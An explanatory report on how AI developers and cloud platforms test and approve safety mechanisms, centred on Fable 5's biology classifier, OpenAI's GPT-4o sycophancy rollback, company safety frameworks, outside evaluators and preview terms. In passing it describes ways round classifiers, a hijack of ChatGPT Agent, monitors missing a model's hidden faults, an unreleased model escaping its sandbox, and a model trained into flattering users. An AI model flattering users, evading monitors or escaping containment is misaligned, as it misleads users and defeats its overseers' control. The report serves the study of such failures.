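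Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. It says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that as of September 2026 biology is among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. A customer whose harmless biology request is blocked this way still pays for it.

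A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some idea of how broad the classifier was around the time of launch. The tester gave Fable 5 and a control, Opus 4.8, the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
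| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The result for high-school biology is more informative, despite the small sample. All 15 questions were blocked, which by the method behind the 3/n rule supports a true rate above about 82% for questions of this kind. The test covered only harmless exam questions, so it does not measure how many dangerous requests the classifier missed.

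### The safety margin and the August update

Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmless, very likely harmless, dual-use (as useful for research as for weapons) and clearly harmful. It wants the classifier to stop the last two groups, and it deliberately blocks the very likely harmless group as well, as a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this margin for the model's cybersecurity classifier and describes it as much larger than in any of the company's previous launches.

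The margin reduces misses because a classifier is least reliable near its boundary, and the margin moves that boundary away from the dangerous requests. It also stops some bypass attempts. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 40. A disguise that lowers a harmful request's score from 70 to 50 fails, but one that lowers it to 30 works. A margin is therefore good protection against clumsy disguises, but much less so against methods that make a harmful request look entirely ordinary, such as scattering it through harmless text.

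Its price is the blocked schoolwork. To reduce it, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier over several weeks that summer:

1. It rewrote the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in much more detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. It produced new training data from the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
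5. It checked that the new version would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research while allowing more harmless requests.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. Users should now be interrupted far less often when they ask about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

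Fallbacks can become rarer because the classifier has improved or because the margin has shrunk, and Anthropic describes both changes. It says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram shows the boundary moving so that many more harmless requests pass. A better classifier can catch the same attacks with fewer false alarms, but a smaller margin leaves less room for error when someone disguises a request. The update may therefore have raised the miss rate, lowered it or left it unchanged.

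### Interpreting the 85% reduction

Anthropic published the reduction but not the starting rate. Fallbacks of all kinds occurred in under 5% of sessions at launch, so biology fallbacks must also have affected under 5%. The improvement may be small for the average user, but it could be very large for a biology student who had been losing access to the model on almost every question. Anthropic's announcement also gives no sample size or separate count of harmless requests.

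It also doesn't give a miss rate for either version. Suppose, as an invented example, that the launch classifier flagged 10,000 biology requests, ten of them dangerous, and that the new one flags 1,500 of the same requests. The reduction is 85% whether the 1,500 include all ten dangerous requests or only five. When dangerous requests are rare, a company can lose half of its protection without any visible effect on its fallback rate.

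There is little outside evidence about what the classifier misses. The external tests that Anthropic described at launch, including more than 1,000 hours of paid attempts to break the safeguards, concern cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card lists a bug bounty among the protections against biological weapons, but its table of contents places the classifier robustness tests in the cyber chapter. Anthropic's earlier published work on Constitutional Classifiers tested protection against questions about biological weapons, but it covered older classifiers with narrower rules, so it is only indirect evidence about this one.

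In a report on misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) found only one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is mildly reassuring, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of that period, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

Cloud customers had a further reason not to rely on the 85% figure. Anthropic updated the classifier on its own products on 6 August, but its help page lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as "to follow". A business using Fable 5 through one of those platforms could read about the improvement while the older classifier was still blocking its requests.

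### Arguments for releasing early

Supporters of early release argue that real use exposes mistakes that tests miss. Customers send combinations of files, questions and instructions that no tester would think of, and they complain when the system wrongly blocks them. Anthropic said one reason for storing all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days was that the data would help it find and reduce false positives.

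The August update supports this argument less than it seems to. Anthropic credits the improvement to rewritten rules, expert comments and new training data, and doesn't say how much it learned from customers' requests. Anthropic could also have counted many of the false positives without blocking anyone, by running the classifier in shadow mode on traffic to Opus 4.8. The best counterargument is that people use a stronger model for different work, so traffic to an older one is an imperfect guide.

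Real traffic also reveals false positives much better than misses, because a student who can't get an answer about giraffes will complain, but someone who gets help with a weapon won't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure of this kind that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

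Anthropic later used another of its models to search what people had typed during those months. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. The harm was probably small. Even so, Anthropic had not learned from eleven months of use that the classifiers were off, and it concluded that other problems of this kind were now more likely.

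The other main argument for early release is that, when the mechanism is an extra layer of protection, people remain exposed while the company perfects it. Fable 5's replacement cybersecurity classifier blocks more harmless requests than the one Amazon's researchers bypassed, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have made little sense if the old one was already failing against a known technique.

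If a model can't be released without the safety mechanism, delaying the mechanism also delays people's access to the model. Anthropic made the broadest version of this argument in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, after the order led the company to suspend Fable 5 over a bypass. It argued that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible for any company at present, and that withdrawing a model whenever someone finds a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company instead aims to make serious bypasses difficult and to detect them quickly through monitoring.

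This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it does not justify releasing a model without a measured miss rate. A company could decide in advance how many attacks may succeed and how many hours of expert work a serious bypass must take, then test until the mechanism meets both limits. Anthropic has published such figures for its cybersecurity classifier. Similar figures for biology would have let outsiders judge whether eight weeks of earlier access was worth the risk.

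Anthropic could also have limited the initial release to vetted biologists, much as cyber defenders received Mythos Preview. It has since opened a verification programme for life scientists. A limited release would have helped the people with the most to gain from the model's biology capabilities, but not the programmers, lawyers and other users who rarely ask about biology. Anthropic mainly had those users in mind when it launched Fable 5 with biology blocked.

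### Arguments against releasing early

Critics can object that early release tests the mechanism on customers who never agreed to it. Fable 5 users can turn off the automatic switch to Opus but not the classifier, and businesses had to accept the storage of their traffic. Anthropic's best reply is that it told people about the broad safeguards at launch and that they could keep using an older model. That defence is fair when the product is new and optional, but much weaker when a company adds an unfinished mechanism to a model that customers have already built into their work, since moving elsewhere may take them months.

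The defence also depends on people knowing when the mechanism has acted. Under a plan it later abandoned, Anthropic would have weakened some answers about AI development without users being able to tell. Notifying customers also cannot secure the consent of other people who might eventually be harmed if the mechanism misses a biology request.

A second objection is that companies find it hard to remove a mechanism once it is in service. Adding a filter looks responsible, but companies that loosen one invite criticism even if most of its blocks were mistakes. The Next Web, for example, mentioned the August update right after describing how Anthropic had rewritten its risk thresholds, and said of the update only that the company had "loosened biology safeguards on a public model". People will also ask who approved the change if the looser filter misses something that later causes harm.

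Fable 5 is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic cut the biology blocks within two months. Anthropic says the model's successor, Fable 5.1, will also allow some searching for software vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had said from the start that the safeguards were too broad and that it meant to narrow them. A company that presents a new filter as finished will find it harder to narrow it later. Cloud distribution adds to the difficulty, because every platform has to receive the new version before all customers benefit.

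The most serious objection is that an unproven mechanism can make a dangerous release seem acceptable. Without the classifiers, Anthropic would have had to keep Fable 5 from the public. AIChief reports that, with the classifiers in place, a spokesperson said customers would benefit sooner "without the risks". Anthropic's own system card makes a more limited claim, rating the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model", with significant uncertainty.

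The contractor incident shows how a developer can base a conclusion on a safety mechanism that does not justify it. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off on the contractor platforms, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk from its models as very low. It has since raised the rating to low and admits that the February report did not consider those platforms.

Commercial pressure can also affect the standard a model has to meet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) argues that companies should honour their risk thresholds even when a particular breach seems harmless, because people rushing to release will find rationalisations. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic believes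 that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, so the model might well have crossed the original threshold.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about which models to release, and he expects them to act cautiously when a model is obviously risky but falls just short of a formal limit. Fable 5 was such a model, and Anthropic blocked almost all biology even though it had concluded that the model was below the higher threshold. But because the model had not crossed the threshold, the extra caution depended on the company's judgment at the time, and Anthropic could relax it in August without publishing a miss rate.

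## How labs and platforms approve a release

After the tests, someone at the company has to decide from the results whether to release. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, scored well, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI relied on the scores and released the update, then began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started.

### The GPT-4o update

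The update was a training change, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such changes. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight of each signal affects the model's behavior.

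The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If users' approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, training favours flattery when

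0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w,

which is true when w is above one third. Moving w from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough to reverse the result, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI's changes had likewise looked beneficial when it tested them one at a time.

The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

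Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Its offline tests, which score the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good.
- In an A/B trial, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for.

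The A/B trial was weak evidence because it scored the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the new signal had trained the model to get good feedback. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would have had the same flaw.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress, and its research on users' emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore had to choose between trusting good metrics and trusting a few people's impressions, and it now says that launching was "the wrong call".

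The withdrawal was quick:

1. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday.
2. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal data had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.
3. On Monday 28 April it started a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the next day and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. It disclosed the testers' doubts only in its longer account of 2 May.

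OpenAI then changed its rules. It said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release. It also promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good, and to consider an early trial phase for volunteers.

OpenAI's promise about testers' impressions addresses the actual mistake, but it is hard to enforce because OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, how serious the objection must be or who can insist on a delay. In April the decision-makers already had the warning and overruled it. A stricter rule would require a named person to answer each objection in writing before launch.

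### The evidence that company rules require

The GPT-4o update also fell outside OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company had revised less than two weeks earlier. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development, where the harm could be thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set comparable rules. All three companies first assess what a model can do. If the model passes a set threshold, they have to argue that their safety mechanisms are good enough.

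Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and staff must write separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. Suitable evidence for the safeguards includes red teaming, the results of public bounties for bypasses, and the number of bypasses that monitoring caught in earlier releases. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. That requirement became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks.

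*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, approves of the revision's clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't set a required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A classifier that misses 5% of dangerous requests and one that misses 0.05% could both pass if OpenAI's leaders judged the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI could set a separate limit for each kind of harm, which would answer the possible objection that a single limit makes no sense when one miss may do a million times as much harm as another.

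The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. OpenAI has also published a companion document on legal compliance, but says the framework remains the foundation for managing its most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

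Anthropic comes closer to setting a fixed standard for safeguards. In version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, it commits to minimum protections for models that cross its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. These are classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", access controls, red teaming and rewards for reporting bypasses. For models that cross the higher threshold, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses.

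The policy doesn't set an error rate for this minimum, but tests by Cunningham and colleagues give some idea of how much testing it would take to show that a new classifier meets it. Their testers found 13 serious bypasses of the 2025 design in 695,000 attempts. By the 3/n rule, a new classifier would have to go through about 160,000 independent attempts without a serious bypass to support a claim that it is no easier to beat than the 2025 design.

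The minimum also leaves Anthropic plenty of room to loosen its safeguards, because Fable 5's launch classifier covered far more of biology than the first Constitutional Classifiers did. Anthropic could make its August cut in biology blocks and still comply, as long as the new classifier is as hard to bypass on the dangerous questions as the 2025 design.

Anthropic presents its evidence in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must describe the safety mechanisms in use and how well they work. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But if it changes the classifier on an existing model, it need only track the change and report it afterwards, generally in the next Risk Report. A customer could use a changed classifier for months before reading Anthropic's assessment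 of it.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asks for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of the company's framework. They explained that the company reviews a safety case before an external launch if the model has reached a "critical capability level", meaning that it could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The safety case must show how Google has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Someone inside the company has to decide what counts as manageable, as with OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize".

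### Who decides and who can object

At OpenAI, a group of internal experts called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can ask for more testing or stronger protections, but it only makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the final decision, so the group cannot block a release. A committee of the board oversees the process.

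Anthropic's procedure for a Risk Report has four steps:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the release or development plans that depend on it can go ahead.
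4. They then send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

The board and the trust normally learn of the decision only after the two executives have made it. Others can still object, since at least 200 employees receive the full report and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

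If the trust demands an outside review of a Risk Report, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish comments within 30 days. The review may appear more than a month after the executives' decision. Anthropic wants outside reviews to be finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but does not yet require this. The policy makes outside review compulsory only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A new biology classifier would not meet those conditions.

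In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had found lapses in its own evaluations. It had finished one round three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it also decided for itself how much the lapses mattered and how to rewrite the rule it had broken. Its current policy adds a roughly annual review by an outside party, which checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were sound.

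Google added a governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework in version 3.1, released in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, is positive about the update overall but calls the governance section thin. It also finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

### Releasing without the evidence

Fortune (2025) reported that, under its framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above medium risk. To make such an exception, the company would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, then publicly admit that it was relaxing its requirements, and it would still keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

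Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its firm promises to delay a release apply only to models that can automate AI research, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every relevant competitor can make a strong case that its models are safe. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

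The argument for this change is that a careful company that stops while others continue may make the world less safe, because it loses its influence and the least careful companies set the pace. But two companies can each use the other to justify weaker safeguards. If one loosens a classifier because its rival's is weaker, the rival may do the same a few months later, and both can truthfully claim to add little risk beyond what already exists. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if such a comparison plays a major role in a decision.

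Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Calvin's complaints included the loss of unilateral commitments, and Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including the aggressive biology filters and the delayed release of Mythos. Those decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety. They don't replace a rule, because nobody outside the company can rely on Anthropic to choose the same way next time.

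GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes a middle position. It favors honesty about a company's limits over promises the company would not keep, and it considers Risk Reports a useful gain in openness, even though they rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
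| Evidence on the safety mechanism | A report that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Risk Reports; for weapons risks, classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers | A safety case showing that the risk is manageable |
| Who decides | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's internal governance |
| Who can object | The Safety Advisory Group and a board committee | Staff, the board and the trust, mostly after the decision | Limited accountability to outsiders |
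| Release without the evidence | Possible if a rival has released a comparable model | Possible; firm promises of delay cover few cases | Google reviews the safety case before launch |

### The platform's own review

A cloud platform can refuse to offer a model whose safeguards it considers too weak. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's new models before release. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model, but later confirmed that a small trial had included results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand.

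This happened in 2022, so it is weak evidence about how the two companies work today, but it shows a general weakness in approval rules. Staff may not think of a small trial as a release, even though it involves real users and the model may be at its least tested. Unless a review board defines "release" to include trials on live traffic, product teams can start one before the board has met.

AWS and Google publish a good deal about the filters they sell and the traffic they store, but customers can't learn from this whether the platform tested another developer's classifier before offering the model. Amazon's researchers reported their method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards after the model had gone on sale, so any earlier review at AWS either missed the technique or did not treat it as a reason to hold the model back. Google's Frontier Safety Framework governs Google's own models, so it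 doesn't cover Claude on Google Cloud.

The developer may also check the platform. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's policy. This review could prevent a platform from offering Claude on terms that undermine its safeguards, but it doesn't give the customer an independent assessment of whether the safeguards work. An insurer choosing a model on Bedrock should ask AWS which safeguards it tested, on which version, and what the miss rate was. If AWS doesn't answer, the insurer should assume that the only evidence comes from the developer.

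### Government testing

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. They ask a developer to:

1. state what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom
2. describe the safeguards it plans to use
3. gather evidence that they are sufficient
4. plan how to reassess them after release
5. judge whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

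Fable 5's biology classifier does well on the first two steps but badly on the third, because Anthropic has published no miss rate for the classifier.

Government testers have also attacked safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser. By combining them with a trick that hijacked the agent, the testers could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This kind of finding is more useful than a general endorsement because it includes a success rate and led to a fix.

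Anthropic says that before it launched Fable 5, its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. The company concluded that they were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, but predicted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

The US government took part in the testing, but this did not guarantee that it would accept the release. Its order led to the model's suspension three days after launch. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Under such a process, a developer would at least know before launch whether a test was advisory or a condition of approval.

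### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers usually see only what the developer chooses to give them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using confidential evidence. Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR had much more access than an ordinary customer, but it still had to know what to ask for.

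In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni* reported that the evaluators would have limited access to Anthropic's offices and tools and could publish without editorial control. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators may not hold shares in Anthropic.

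Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes some of the terms of METR's evaluation of Claude models. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic's staff may share almost everything with them except user data, legal material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in a few categories fixed in advance. Evaluators fall into three tiers, depending on how much they can see and whether they need permission to publish. OpenAI has said it will also admit outside evaluators.

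The exclusion of user data may be the most important limit for safety classifiers, because an evaluator who can't read the blocked requests has to accept the company's word on which were harmless. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting METR choose a random sample of those requests and having staff remove personal details from it.

Early results suggest that giving evaluators access can produce criticism as well as approval. According to Mowshowitz's post, one METR review questioned the method of a risk report but agreed that the risk is low. The evaluators influence a release mainly through what they publish, since Anthropic's policy still leaves the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, goes further and proposes principles for legislation.

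Anthropic has meanwhile tried to rely less on outsiders for testing. It aimed to develop an internal method that could find at least as many significant bypasses of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with the reward programmes it ran for biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic could use the system to repeat the same tests every time it retrains a classifier. But the result doesn't show how many bypasses remain, and Anthropic made the comparison itself.

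### Safety cases

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the next six months", and splits it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately instead of arguing over a general impression of safety.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses this structure for the risk that a model works against its makers' intentions. Among its main claims are:

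- models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly
- the expected harm from known faults in their aims is low
- severe, pervasive faults that nobody has found are very unlikely
- Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such hidden faults did exist.

The last claim depends on safety mechanisms such as monitoring. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 5% chance of a hidden fault, and monitoring misses 20% of the resulting harm. The chance that the fault exists and gets past the monitor is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%. But a model with a hidden fault may be good at avoiding detection. If that raises the monitor's miss rate to 80%, the combined chance is 4%. Both estimates might look reasonable on their own, so a reviewer has to check whether the estimated miss rate still holds if the model has the fault.

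Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may catch gaps and errors with little effort, but it isn't independent, because the assessment is about Anthropic's own models.

Companies have mostly used safety cases for finished models. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using them for training as well. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep the model from reaching outside systems. Once staff start using the model, OpenAI also tests its aims and monitors its behaviour. It adds protections against customer misuse at the last stage.

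A safety case for training is harder to make than one for release because the model doesn't exist yet. Developers can test earlier models and estimate how the next one will differ, but much of the argument must rest on containment. In August, according to eWeek, OpenAI was tightening its sandboxes after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. A good safety case would therefore include the developer's attempts to break its own sandbox and a plan for stopping the run if the model gets out.

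On 30 November OpenAI extended the idea to the whole industry. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold. They would first have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. A shared rule would remove the excuse that a rival has already gone ahead, and careful companies would lose less business by waiting. It would work only if the companies agreed on what "well enough" means and let someone else check. OpenAI's own framework still leaves both decisions to its leadership.

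## Preview terms, legal duties and the division of responsibility

After a company approves a safety mechanism, it must decide on what terms to offer it to customers. Cloud providers label a feature "preview" or "beta" while it is on trial, and "generally available" when they sell it with full support terms. An insurer that turns on a preview filter in its claims assistant takes on nearly all the financial risk of the filter failing.

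### What customers accept with a preview

The table compares AWS's service terms (updated May 2026), Microsoft's preview terms (updated November 2026), and Google's terms for pre-release products, including its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None | None |
| Service level agreement | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
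| Support | No specific promise for betas | May not cover previews | May not cover previews |
| Data | Not for sensitive data unless AWS says otherwise | Microsoft may store prompts and answers, and staff may review flagged ones | Customers may not pass generated output to third parties without permission |
| Production use | "For evaluation purposes", with no outright ban | Not intended for production; banned for early-access previews | Banned unless Google permits it in writing |
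| Withdrawal | At any time | At any time | At any time |

The limit on liability matters more to the insurer than the missing warranty. AWS caps its total liability for a beta at what the customer paid for that beta in the 12 months before the claim. If the insurer pays $300 a month for a preview filter and a miss costs it $2 million, it can recover at most $3,600 from AWS, or nothing if the preview is free.

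AWS also owns customers' "test observations" about a beta and treats them as confidential. An insurer that found its preview filter blocking one in ten questions about water damage could tell AWS, but it could not publish the figure or warn another insurer. For its services in general, AWS lets customers publish benchmarks that include enough detail for others to repeat the test, so it restricts outside evidence most during a filter's beta, when that evidence would be most useful.

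Preview terms differ most on production use. AWS doesn't forbid an insurer from running a beta filter in a live assistant, but it tells customers not to process sensitive data with one, and claims files contain many medical and financial details. Since at least September 2025, Google has banned commercial and production use of its generative AI previews unless it gives written permission. That permission can appear in a product's documentation, so a customer has to check this for each feature.

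In its terms for a preview of Azure confidential virtual machines, Microsoft warned that previews may have weaker privacy and security measures than its ordinary services, and told customers not to use them for personal data. A safety filter reads everything that passes through an application, including any personal data, so it is poorly suited to a preview with such terms.

Several safety features are now on trial. In November 2026 Microsoft listed three in Foundry:

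- Safety Evaluations use AI to generate harmful material and test how a customer's application responds.
- The AI Red Teaming Agent simulates attacks on the application.
- Custom categories in Content Safety let a customer define a new kind of forbidden content by giving examples.

The first two test other safeguards, so their errors affect how customers judge those safeguards. If the red-teaming agent misses a weakness, the customer may conclude that its own filter is sound.

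Microsoft also warns that preview models may produce more harmful content or be easier to jailbreak, and it makes customers responsible for adding suitable protection, such as Content Safety. A customer who did so by putting a preview filter in front of a preview model would have no warranty on either.

General availability helps the insurer mainly by giving it time to replace a filter. AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function of a generally available service, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' contracts. That is long enough to find and test a replacement. But the promise covers discontinuation, and a filter can become much less accurate while AWS still offers it.

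### Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks are a feature of Bedrock Guardrails that tests answers against a customer's written rules. AWS introduced them in preview in December 2024 and made them generally available in August 2025.

Suppose the insurer's policy accepts storm claims within 60 days and also accepts later ones from customers who were in hospital. Setting up and running the check takes five steps:

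1. The insurer uploads the policy, and a language model extracts the facts that matter. Here these are the number of days, whether the customer was in hospital, and whether the claim is eligible.
2. The model writes the policy as rules that connect those facts. One rule is that a claim made after day 60 by a customer who was not in hospital is ineligible.
3. The insurer's staff read the rules, correct them and try them on examples.
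4. When the assistant answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into the same facts.
5. A solver, which is a conventional program for working out logical consequences, compares the answer with the rules.

Let P be the policy, Q the facts in the question and C the claim in the answer. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The solver looks for a consistent way to fill in any missing facts:

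- If P ∧ Q ∧ ¬C is impossible, the answer follows from the policy.
- If P ∧ Q ∧ C is impossible, the answer contradicts the policy.
- If both combinations are possible, the answer depends on something that nobody has stated.

(If neither is possible, the question itself conflicts with the policy.)

An employee asks about a claim made on day 75, and the assistant replies that it is eligible. The solver can't confirm or reject this answer, because eligibility depends on whether the customer was in hospital or at home, and the employee hasn't said. A useful assistant would ask where the customer was. If the employee adds that the customer was at home throughout, the solver can prove the answer wrong.

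This is an advantage over a filter that gives only a score, because the insurer can see which rule and which missing fact produced the result. But the proof doesn't cover the translation. If the employee writes that the customer "was laid up for a month" and the language model records a hospital stay, the proof will be valid but based on a misreading. The solver also can't check whether the customer was in hospital.

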